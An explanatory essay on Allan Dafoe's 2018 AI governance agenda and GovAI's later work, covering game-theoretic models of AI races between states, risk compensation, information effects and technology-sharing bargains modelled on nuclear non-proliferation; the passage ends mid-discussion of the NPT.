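# Allan Dafoe and GovAI on AI Races Between States and International Cooperation

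## Dafoe, GovAI and the 2018 research agenda

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist and the founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation that advises governments and companies on how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. In August 2018, when GovAI was still part of the University of Oxford, he published *AI Governance*, a 53-page research agenda. Among many other questions, Dafoe (2018) asked why countries might race to build powerful AI, how a race would affect safety, and how countries could avoid or end one. GovAI staff and their collaborators later developed these questions into their own line of research, building mathematical models of races, proposing designs for international agencies, and studying how one country could check what another does with its computers.

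### From great-power war to AI

Before he worked on AI, Dafoe studied war and peace at Yale. The Oxford Martin School's profile, *Allan Dafoe*, says his research covered peace between great powers, why liberal states rarely fight each other, and reputation and honour as motives for war. He had followed AI since his student days. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he recalled telling friends not to worry yet, because machines still could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the London company DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo, a program that could beat them. Dafoe had planned to wait for tenure before working on AI, but he now contacted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread concern about advanced AI.

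Dafoe brought with him an older interest in technological determinism, roughly the idea that technology shapes societies more than societies shape technology. He wrote his master's thesis on it, and one of his cases was nineteenth-century Japan, where the Tokugawa rulers wanted to keep their country closed but American warships forced it open. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits what any group can choose for itself. He made the same point to 80,000 Hours in 2025, saying that technology only creates options and that competition pushes everyone to take them.

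GovAI traces its history to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016. An Oxford programme followed in 2017, and in 2018 Dafoe founded the centre inside the Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's status there depended on his appointment. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

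Dafoe has stayed at the company, now Google DeepMind. GovAI's 2026 staff list, *Team*, includes him as an affiliate and gives his job at Google DeepMind as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. Older profiles give his title as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance. In a July 2024 biography, Dafoe described that job as overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment, mitigation protocols, strategy and policy. He wrote the agenda on avoiding AI races but now works for one of the companies competing to build the technology, which may affect the papers he has co-written since joining.

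### What the agenda covers

Dafoe wrote a first draft of the agenda in July 2017, and version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018. He defined the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to make the development and use of advanced AI as beneficial as possible. He distinguished this from AI safety, the technical study of how to build AI that behaves as intended. Governance, in his sense, concerns whether the people building AI have the incentives, time, training and organisational backing to do it well.

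Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory comes to believe that one big push would give it superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic domains such as hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Nobody would know which capability would come first or how hard it would be to make safe. He asked what the laboratory and governments should do, and what they would wish they had prepared. Dafoe did not consider the scenario remote, though it sounded that way in 2018. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within a decade, and about 25% within two, but he warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable.

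The agenda focuses on extreme risks. Dafoe explained in the preface that he chose them because they often need early attention, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because he was writing for scholars, officials and donors who already cared most about extreme stakes. Many of these readers belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He said the focus did not mean he thought extreme outcomes were likely, or even that they were the most important ones. The agenda sets out what would matter if the stakes were extreme, and does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

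He named four sources of catastrophe:

- **Robust totalitarianism.** Lie detection, ubiquitous sensors, social manipulation and autonomous weapons could shift power from publics to rulers and keep it there.
- **Great-power war, possibly nuclear.** AI could give an advantage to whoever strikes first, or shift power so quickly that a state starts a preventive war. It could also speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
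- **Superhuman AI whose goals do not match human values.** Dafoe thought this danger likely to be much greater if laboratories and countries are racing, since safety work takes time and resources.
- **Erosion of values through competition.** Even a world that escapes the other three could find each actor giving up, step by step, the things it cares about in order to keep its wealth and power.

Competition between states figures directly in the last three of these risks. Dafoe treated all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, so he put great weight on institutions. He wrote that the right institutions could radically reduce the risks and might even eliminate them, but that without such institutions it might take "a technical miracle" to get through safely.

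In much of the literature, *transformative AI* means AI whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe used the term more loosely, for AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and reserved "revolutionary impacts" for effects on that larger scale. He worried that too narrow a definition would lead people to overlook developments that look small but have huge consequences. He noted that the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

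The body of the agenda is divided into three "clusters", which Dafoe explained by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe, which he compared to physical constraints such as the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* corresponds to the developers, residents and businesses who want different things from the city and may harm each other in pursuing them. *AI ideal governance* corresponds to the master plan, and covers what everyone would choose to build if they could cooperate. Dafoe had used nearly the same division in a talk at Stanford in January 2018. In the talk's abstract, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), the only conflict he singled out under politics was an international arms race.

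International security comes third in the agenda's discussion of AI politics, after domestic politics and the international economy, but Dafoe introduced it with the words "Potentially most importantly". His reasons appear in the neighbouring chapters. He thought the questions about domestic politics mattered less if very general AI arrived within ten years. He thought the economic questions mattered most in a world where AI did not yet give anyone a strategic military benefit, because once it did, security concerns would probably take priority. The international security chapter is only about seven pages long. It starts with near-term problems such as autonomous weapons and cyber-operations, then discusses the chance that governments will close off AI research and treat it as a matter of national security, and finally covers race dynamics and ways out of a race.

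Most of this consists of questions. Dafoe asked how sure a leading team can be that it is still ahead, whether closing off its research would help it stay there, and which states would form coalitions. He also asked what might set off a race, such as a public shock like Sputnik or a private warning to leaders like the letter in which Einstein and Szilard told Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. He answered few of these questions, and he told readers that the document was not authoritative and did not set priorities for their work.

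An early reader made the same observation in an online forum, commenting that most sections were just lists of interesting questions, though fairly comprehensive ones, while the section on avoiding arms races did more to break the problem into parts. That seems fair. In that section, Dafoe ranked possible remedies from informal norms to permanent institutions, listed conditions that make cooperation more likely, and sketched four kinds of international body. The rest of the agenda is less structured, and he called the cluster on ideal governance the least developed.

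The agenda long served as an introduction to the field. GovAI says it "helped define and shape" AI governance as a subject, though this is the organisation's own judgement. More tellingly, AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that many newcomers take, used Dafoe's chapter on international security in its fourth week.

### Races for a prize and races out of fear

Dafoe wrote that the defining feature of a **technology race** is large gains from relative advantage, meaning that those developing a technology benefit greatly from being ahead of their rivals. For example, if two drug companies are working on the same molecule, the first to file gets the patent, and the other may get nothing for years of work.

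**Arms race** is a narrower term, for rival states building up their military power in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. People often use it for milder kinds of AI competition. Dafoe complained to Wiblin and Harris that much of the talk was about competition for talented staff or rivalry between firms such as Google and Facebook, neither of which was military.

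**Relative gains** are gains measured against a rival's. Suppose a trade deal would make one country 2% richer and its neighbour 5% richer. Both would gain, but the first country may refuse if it fears its neighbour, since it would end up weaker by comparison. Dafoe thought focusing on relative gains in AI was foolish if it made safe development less likely, because he considered both the benefits of safe AI and the damage from unsafe AI vast.

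The **security dilemma** is the oldest of these ideas in the study of war, and its best-known treatment is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. For example, a country might build a missile shield purely to protect its cities. Its rival, no longer sure that its own missiles would get through, can't count on them to deter an attack, so it builds more. The first country then feels less safe than it did before it built the shield. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credited Jervis with the rational basis for a "spiral model", in which states that want only security can still drive each other into competition.

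That gives two different reasons to race. In a race for a prize, each side races because winning is worth a lot, and it would do so even if it were certain that the other meant no harm. In a spiral, each side would be content to stop and keeps going only because it can't be sure of the other's intentions. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a government would do if it knew for certain that its rival had given up. It would slow down in a spiral but carry on in a race for a prize. Openness and reassurance can therefore calm a spiral, but they do little to stop a race for a prize.

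AI gives states both reasons. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear energy was useful but never crucial, whereas AI looked to him like a new electricity that could invigorate every part of the economy. Even a fully reassured government would want those economic gains. A capable AI system built for one task can also often do another that neighbouring states consider dangerous, so outsiders will find it hard to tell peaceful work from preparations for conflict, and that uncertainty feeds a spiral.

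The belief that AI is strategically important can be enough on its own to start a race. Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which newspapers and defence analysts repeated widely. Putin had said it off the cuff, at a televised event where he was congratulating Russian students on their science projects, and had added that Russia would share its AI with the world. But if a government concludes from such a remark that another government sees AI as strategic, it has to worry about how the other will act on that belief, even if it does not share it. Public alarm may also start a race when leaders themselves are not afraid. In the agenda, Dafoe recalled that American intelligence had known about Soviet progress before Sputnik, and that the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to play the satellite down. Within months,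 public alarm had pushed the country into reorganising its technology policy.

Scholars of international relations disagree about how far reassurance could help. Jervis held that the security dilemma is stronger in some conditions than in others, and looked for the ones in which states can cooperate. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, friendly signals between Washington and Beijing will achieve little, and any agreement on AI would have to rest on something firmer, such as inspection.

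Dafoe discusses both pressures in the agenda's chapter on international security. He defines the race by the gains from being ahead, and counts the risk that a partner will break an agreement among the obstacles to ending it. He uses the term "security dilemma" in an earlier section on the strategic properties of AI but not in this chapter, where his language is closer to that of a race for a prize.

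### What GovAI works on now

GovAI is now much larger and has a different focus. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025, ended that year with 40 full-time staff, and spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as the year before. The main workstreams in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) are risk management at AI companies, threat modelling (for instance, working out how much AI could help someone start an epidemic), US policy, the economics of AI, the design of regulation, and the governance of AI agents, none of which is about relations between states.

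GovAI's international work appears mainly under the heading of policy engagement. Its researchers attended the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 and worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to survey experts on risk thresholds. GovAI also seconded two people to the OECD. In September, GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group brought together 10 to 15 experts to discuss, among other things, whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. The role of international coordination is still one of GovAI's four broad research questions. Its plans for 2026 include new work on how states use AI, including for military purposes, which is the part of the plans closest to the 2018 chapter.

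Many of the people who did GovAI's international work have moved elsewhere, often while keeping a link to GovAI. Robert Trager is co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025) and remains GovAI's International Governance Lead. Toby Ord, who served on GovAI's board in 2025, is a senior researcher at the Oxford initiative. Lennart Heim, who works on the governance of computing power, is at the American think tank RAND. Eric Drexler, who has argued that great powers stand to gain more from cooperating over AI than from fighting over it, is at RAND Europe.

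GovAI's 2025 paper on sharing the benefits of AI between countries shows how spread out the group has become. Heim was one of the paper's authors. Claire Dennis, the lead author, was also a research affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative (AIGI), which says she went on to the British government's AI Safety Institute. Stephen Clare became lead writer of the next International AI Safety Report. Sam Manning is still at GovAI.

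Besides Dafoe, Google DeepMind employs Joslyn Barnhart, a GovAI affiliate, as a senior research scientist, and Lewis Ho, who works on its strategy and governance team. Ho led a 2023 paper on international institutions for AI, with Dafoe, Barnhart and Trager among his co-authors. He came from a doctoral programme at Stanford, not from GovAI. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, went to OpenAI and then the British government. GovAI lists her as chief technology officer of what is now the AI Security Institute and as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

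## Why states might race, and when a race is most dangerous

In the agenda's chapter on international security, Dafoe argued briefly that a race would be dangerous. Advanced AI could give its owners extreme power and wealth, so states gain a great deal from being ahead of their rivals. This gives them strong reasons to sacrifice other things they value, such as safety, transparency or democracy, for a better chance of winning. Dafoe also suspected that great caution before deployment might be close to both necessary and sufficient for making powerful AI safe. If so, racing states will take less care than they should, even by their own standards. A government that spends an extra year on tests protects every country from an accident, but only that government loses time, and a less careful rival may win as a result.

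The claim about caution is the most open to doubt, and Dafoe put it forward only as a worry. The argument is strongest when extra time would make AI safer. Hurrying does little harm if making AI safe takes little time, and if nobody knows how to make it safe, a few more months of testing may not help much either.

States have taken such risks before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on risky technology races, opens with the physicists who met at Berkeley in 1942 to plan the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end complex life on Earth. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some of the physicists were still worried when they first tested the bomb in 1945. The United States had built it partly out of fear of a German bomb. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial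 Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

### Why states find it hard to hold back

Dafoe doubted that states could simply choose to be careful, because he already believed that competition pushes societies into adopting technology. In a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*, he called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Many sociologists of technology reject such theories because the history of any single invention is full of dead ends and competing visions. Dafoe agreed with them about individual inventions, but thought that competition removes much of the choice over longer periods and across many societies. Farming spread even though, as he told 80,000 Hours, the median person's health and welfare probably fell after the agricultural revolution.

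*Technological Change and the International System*, a peer-reviewed article, provides independent support for part of this. It links faster adoption of technology to stronger competition between states, because leaders who feel vulnerable are more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. On this account, the pressure varies with the distribution of power, so it is less constant than Dafoe's theory might suggest.

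The pressure is hardest to control between great powers. In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe described their situation as anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can make and enforce laws for them. He thought this explained why the world spends $2 trillion a year on its armed forces and keeps about 2,000 nuclear warheads on high alert. Competition under anarchy also makes states less cautious about AI. The US Department of Defense long prioritized keeping a human in control of autonomous weapons, but even supporters of that policy conceded that it could not work where a weapon must respond instantly.

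Dafoe tried to estimate how much risk two rivals would accept in a race. He used the war of attrition, a game in which each side keeps raising the risk until one gives up. Under the usual simplifying assumptions, each player's expected bid is a third of the prize's value. Dafoe concluded that a leader who thinks winning the AI race matters as much as avoiding nuclear war should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. This figure is a benchmark from auction theory, and nobody has measured how real leaders would behave.

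Dafoe expected a real AI race to be worse than a theoretical one. An auction for $10 in which every bidder must pay can raise far more than $10, because some people don't see the trap until they have already bid. Leaders in an AI race would also be inexperienced, facing risks that nobody has lived through and rivals whose precautions they can't observe. Each side might come to believe that it was careful and the other reckless, and take more risks in response. A leader who feels that national honour or the regime's survival is at stake may keep racing long after the technology itself has stopped being worth it.

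### How a lead buys safety

In the agenda, Dafoe called it "a plausible and important proposition" that races are more dangerous the smaller the leader's margin, and asked whether this was robust. If it is true, he wrote, leading developers should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to others.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that points to the same conclusion. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

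A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is **enmity**, or how bad each team considers a rival's victory. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard gives up when the second is at least as large as the first, which happens when *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore picks the highest safety level that keeps the laggard out:

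*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the lead is also 0.5, the risk is zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk of disaster over all the leads that could arise by chance. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a 67% risk for two fully hostile teams. Halving enmity lowers that risk to 42%, and having five hostile teams instead of two raises it from 67% to 83%.

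The model supports the agenda's proposition partly because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the model, a laggard can affect the outcome only by frightening the leader, not by deploying something dangerous itself.

### The frustrated laggard

A footnote in Dafoe's agenda cites the economist Johannes Hörner's 2004 model, which has the opposite result. In it, a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Stafford and colleagues later showed that either pattern can occur, depending on how hostile the two sides are and how capable the laggard is.

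In their model, two states try to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, both states see where they stand, then decide simultaneously whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, at level 2 and above, a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. This choice is the **safety-performance tradeoff**.

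If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides who goes first. If there is no win or disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of learning more, and another round begins. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

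Each side loses 1 in a disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the other side loses *e*, which again stands for enmity and is always between 0 and 1. Both states would therefore accept defeat if the only alternative were certain disaster. The model does not cover a leader who would rather see both countries destroyed than lose to the other.

A simplified example shows why the laggard gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose the race if it waits, while rushing out what it has gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. At enmity 0.8, its expected loss is 0.8 if it waits and 0.58 if it gambles, so it gambles. At enmity 0.2, its expected loss is 0.2 if it waits and 0.22 if it gambles, so it waits.

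A laggard that catches up can get the same performance more safely, because it knows more. In one case that Stafford and colleagues worked through, a single attempt by a laggard at the lower level of performance has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1% once it has caught up. Catching up therefore reduces the risk when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is already good enough to win. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard holds back until it has caught up, and then both sides start deploying. In those conditions a close race is more dangerous, as the agenda proposed.

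This complicates the advice to keep capabilities from spreading. Holding a hostile rival back may be safe if it leaves the rival with no hope of winning, but dangerous if the rival could still win by taking risks. Stafford and colleagues considered whether other countries should help the laggard catch up or help the leader pull further ahead, but warned against using the model to justify either. They thought it might be better to reduce enmity or to dissuade both sides from using the technology.

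More enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, while the other factors can raise or lower it. Stafford and colleagues gave the example that if the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to build it first, but Russia might.

### Risk compensation

Making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous, because states in the model, like people, sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks. This is called **risk compensation**.

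In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity at 0.3 and gave the cautious version of the technology a 5% chance of causing a disaster at each use. They then varied the risk of the most powerful version. If that risk is above about 20%, both states wait while one is behind, and use only the cautious version if the other catches up. If it is below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have. If researchers cut the risk from 21% to 16%, each use is safer, but the states now use the technology straight away. On the paper's numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from roughly 4% to roughly 17%.

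Further improvements do reduce the danger, because by then the states are already using the riskiest version and can't offset the improvements by taking more risk. For the same reason, safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Stafford and colleagues suggested that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to reduce the danger, or make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. This advice is hard to follow because nobody can say where the threshold lies for a real AI system.

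The paper is a preliminary draft from November 2022, and its numbers are illustrative. Where several outcomes were possible, Stafford and colleagues reported the least dangerous one, so real races could be more dangerous. Their main results still held under several changes to the model, including more than two competitors and accidents that harm only the state responsible. The model assumes a fixed speed of research, whereas real governments can spend more to go faster.

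### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both capabilities. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

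That would be an argument for secrecy, but it depends on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery and colleagues instead gave each team a probability of winning and added a number, *m*, for how decisive a small lead is. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is the case in which *m* is infinite. In one simulation with enmity at 0.9, knowing a rival's capability increased the danger only when *m* was above about 6.

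States that learn how close their rivals are may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and drastically cut safety. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), concludes that shared knowledge is safer except in highly decisive races. Emery and colleagues thought that AI would be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if nobody knew which algorithms would work. Good intelligence about a rival could therefore calm a race in one period and intensify it in another.

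They also let the loser's carelessness contribute to a disaster. This raises the risk, partly because the loser usually cut more corners, and partly because each side has less reason to be careful when its own precautions cover only part of the danger.

### Evidence from companies

Much of the direct evidence on AI comes from firms. Dafoe's handbook chapter cites two fatal cases, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner and Uber's attempt to catch up in self-driving cars, in which commercial pressure seems to have led to excessive risk. He also points to research that views aviation's safety institutions more favourably, which suggests that strong rules can restrain competitors.

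In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage argued that the leading AI companies were already cutting corners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Outside testers typically got a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months. Brundage accepted that better testing methods explained some of the change.

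The company policies are the stronger evidence because their rules follow the logic of the race models, which shows that firms expect competition to affect their safety standards. This evidence applies only partly to governments, which have other aims and other means of control.

### Objections to the idea of a race

Some critics worry that talk of a race could help to create one. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the rhetoric and risks of an AI race, and the agenda cites their paper on the question of how far governments and publics already think in these terms. The worry fits the models. Language that presents a rival's success as a catastrophe raises enmity, and in the models higher enmity never makes a race safer.

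Dafoe has conceded part of this. In the handbook chapter he again objected to the term "arms race" and suggested "strategic technology competition" as more accurate. But he told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history need to be realistic about what is possible, or they will waste effort on changes the system resists. By 2022 the United States was subsidising chip factories at home and restricting chip exports to China, while China invested heavily in its own production. Milder language would not have stopped those policies, though it might affect how each side interprets the next one.

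In her essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows what its rivals can do, before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan across many fields. She compared this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. She therefore disputed the assumption that speed is the problem, arguing that a quicker transition would shorten the period of uncertainty and that AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

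Kreps's argument relies on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumed that governments could observe their rivals' test results and use of computing power, and she admitted that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thought that the pace itself leads companies and countries to neglect safety. If he is right, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty but leave less time to make the technology safe. Kreps's case is strongest where states have already agreed to let each other observe their work.

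Another objection is to the models' assumption that one side wins the prize at a single moment. James Fearon, also writing in the collection, doubts that AGI would let any country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or move its weapons, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual attack. Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) focuses on how a technology spreads rather than on which country invents it first. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) similarly compares AI with electricity, whose military effects were broader than those of a single weapon.

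If AI is like electricity, the race may have no finish line, and falling behind early would matter less, which should make states more patient. But Dafoe argues in the handbook chapter that competition could then last much longer. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, another warhead adds little, whereas each advance in AI may bring a further advantage.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies do much of the AI development and follow their own timetables. A government might want to slow down when its companies do not, or the reverse. Even if Fearon is right about the prize, leaders may believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warned that such a belief could lead a government to attack first.

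## When rivals could agree to stop racing

A state that wants to leave a race can stop on its own, force its rival to stop, or agree with the rival that both will hold back. In his 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe thought states would stop alone more readily if their leaders saw the risks realistically and had an easier way out. But when one side holds back, its rival may become more ambitious, which cancels part of the gain in safety. Using force to end a race can be as dangerous as the race.

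Mutual restraint requires more of governments, which have to agree on which actions are too risky, find a way to observe each other, and make compliance worthwhile, usually by threatening sanctions. One of the main obstacles is a tradeoff between transparency, which countries need in order to trust each other, and security. For example, an inspector who visits a data centre to check which models are trained there also learns where it is and how well its owners protect it, which could help an attacker.

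### From norms to institutions

In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe ranked the possible political solutions from least to most formal. **Norms** are shared understandings of which visible actions are unacceptable and how others will punish them. They can arise without anyone signing anything, but they tend to be crude and may target the wrong behaviour. **Agreements** ("soft law") and **treaties** spell out what counts as compliance. They can work better than norms if well drafted, but they require more cooperation. **Institutions** such as the World Trade Organization add a permanent staff that can settle unclear cases, check compliance, prepare further negotiations and sometimes enforce the rules.

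Dafoe noted that international cooperation often begins with norms, then progresses to weak bilateral or regional treaties, and finally to institutions. He gave little weight to customary law, in which norms become legal obligations, because great powers recognise no court that could apply it to them.

He also offered six conjectures about when states are more likely to cooperate over transformative AI, and compared AI with other fields on each of them:

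| Cooperation is likelier when... | How AI looked to Dafoe in 2018 |
|---|---|
| both sides see a strong interest in a deal, because racing is very dangerous or cooperation very rewarding, and acting alone achieves little | Possibly better than other fields, if states came to see an unrestricted race as a threat to human survival |
| they already trust each other | Possibly better, since China and the West got on fairly well by the standards of past arms races |
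| they agree on what a deal should require, which is easier if it is simple, appealing and stable | Worse |
| compliance is easy to check, in public and quickly | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| cheating does little harm to the side that complies | Worse, though new technical methods might help |
| neither side has much else to gain by cheating | Worse |

The harm from cheating depends partly on **breakout time**, the time a state that abandons an agreement would need to gain a decisive advantage. If a state needs two years and the others notice after three months, they have 21 months to respond, but if it needs only two months, they find out too late. Faster detection can therefore partly make up for a shorter breakout time, and a longer breakout time for slower detection. Dafoe thought cheating would also do less harm if the technology favoured defenders, or if everyone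 could predict that the next few years of AI would not be transformative.

He didn't test these conjectures or say how much weight each deserves. They are plausible, but a government could meet four of the conditions and still refuse a deal because of the other two.

### Trading technology for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposed a deal that might last between rivals. In this **technology-sharing bargain**, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up pursuing the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

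In their model, two states build up a stock of AI discoveries. In each round, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs money, may produce a discovery, and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery at the frontier could be the breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. In every later round, the state that made the breakthrough benefits and the other loses.

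Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the deal ends for good and both do whatever they would have done without it, which usually means racing. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself, so the laggard accepts from the start that it will lose. In return, the laggard receives a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested, and it pays for none of the research. Accidents are also less frequent because only one country is experimenting.

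One of Stafford and Trager's examples shows why each side might keep its word. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The other payoffs, per round, are:

- Research costs the state that does it 1, and the accidents it risks cost each side 0.25 on average.
- A discovery is worth 0.9 to the leader while only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each side once both have it.
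- After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4.

A laggard that keeps the deal saves 1.25 a round and still learns about as fast as it would have on its own. Breaking the deal gives it a chance to win, but that chance is worth taking only when it is just one discovery behind.

The leader faces the opposite choice. Keeping the deal guarantees victory and spares it the laggard's accidents, which would lower its payoff by 0.25 a round. Breaking the deal lets it hold back a discovery, which gains it 0.45 a round. When the leader is three or more discoveries ahead, the laggard has so little chance of catching up that the leader would rather break the deal. Both sides therefore keep the deal only when the gap is exactly two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

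The effect appears only when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out. If they are worth a lot, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between the rivals.

High stakes can make a bargain possible. If the harm from losing is 1 a round instead of 4, the laggard will accept the deal at any gap, but the leader will break it at every gap because it has too little to fear from a race. This result complicates the lesson of the earlier race models, in which greater enmity never makes a race safer.

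### Why not just pay the laggard?

A single large payment won't work unless someone can enforce the contract, since the laggard can take the money and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to compete and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and will go back to racing just before it happens. The leader expects that and stops paying sooner, so the laggard would leave sooner still, and the deal unravels back to the first payment.

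Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader knows it will face a serious competitor if it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager found that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far away, sharing works and payments don't. In other cases, only payments work. If discoveries are slow, for instance, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the laggard.

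They also tested what happens when one side can cheat secretly. In one version, the laggard can do secret research, but an accident or open use of its findings would expose it. It may still choose to comply if the breakthrough is many rounds away or accidents are very damaging. In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two sides agree on a fixed schedule of one transfer every few rounds. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

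So the bargain doesn't need perfect monitoring. But in each version only one side is unable to monitor the other, and both still know how far apart they were at the start. Stafford and Trager accepted that real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and it doesn't settle how governments would measure a "unit" of AI knowledge. It suggests, as one option, that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. I worry more about the laggard's side of the deal. A government would have to promise in advance to let its main rival be first to a technology that could change the balance of power. The model has no moves after that point, so the laggard can't punish a leader that misuses its victory.

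### Did this work for nuclear weapons?

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers particularly wanted them to join. The superpowers revised the draft, and under Article IV all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

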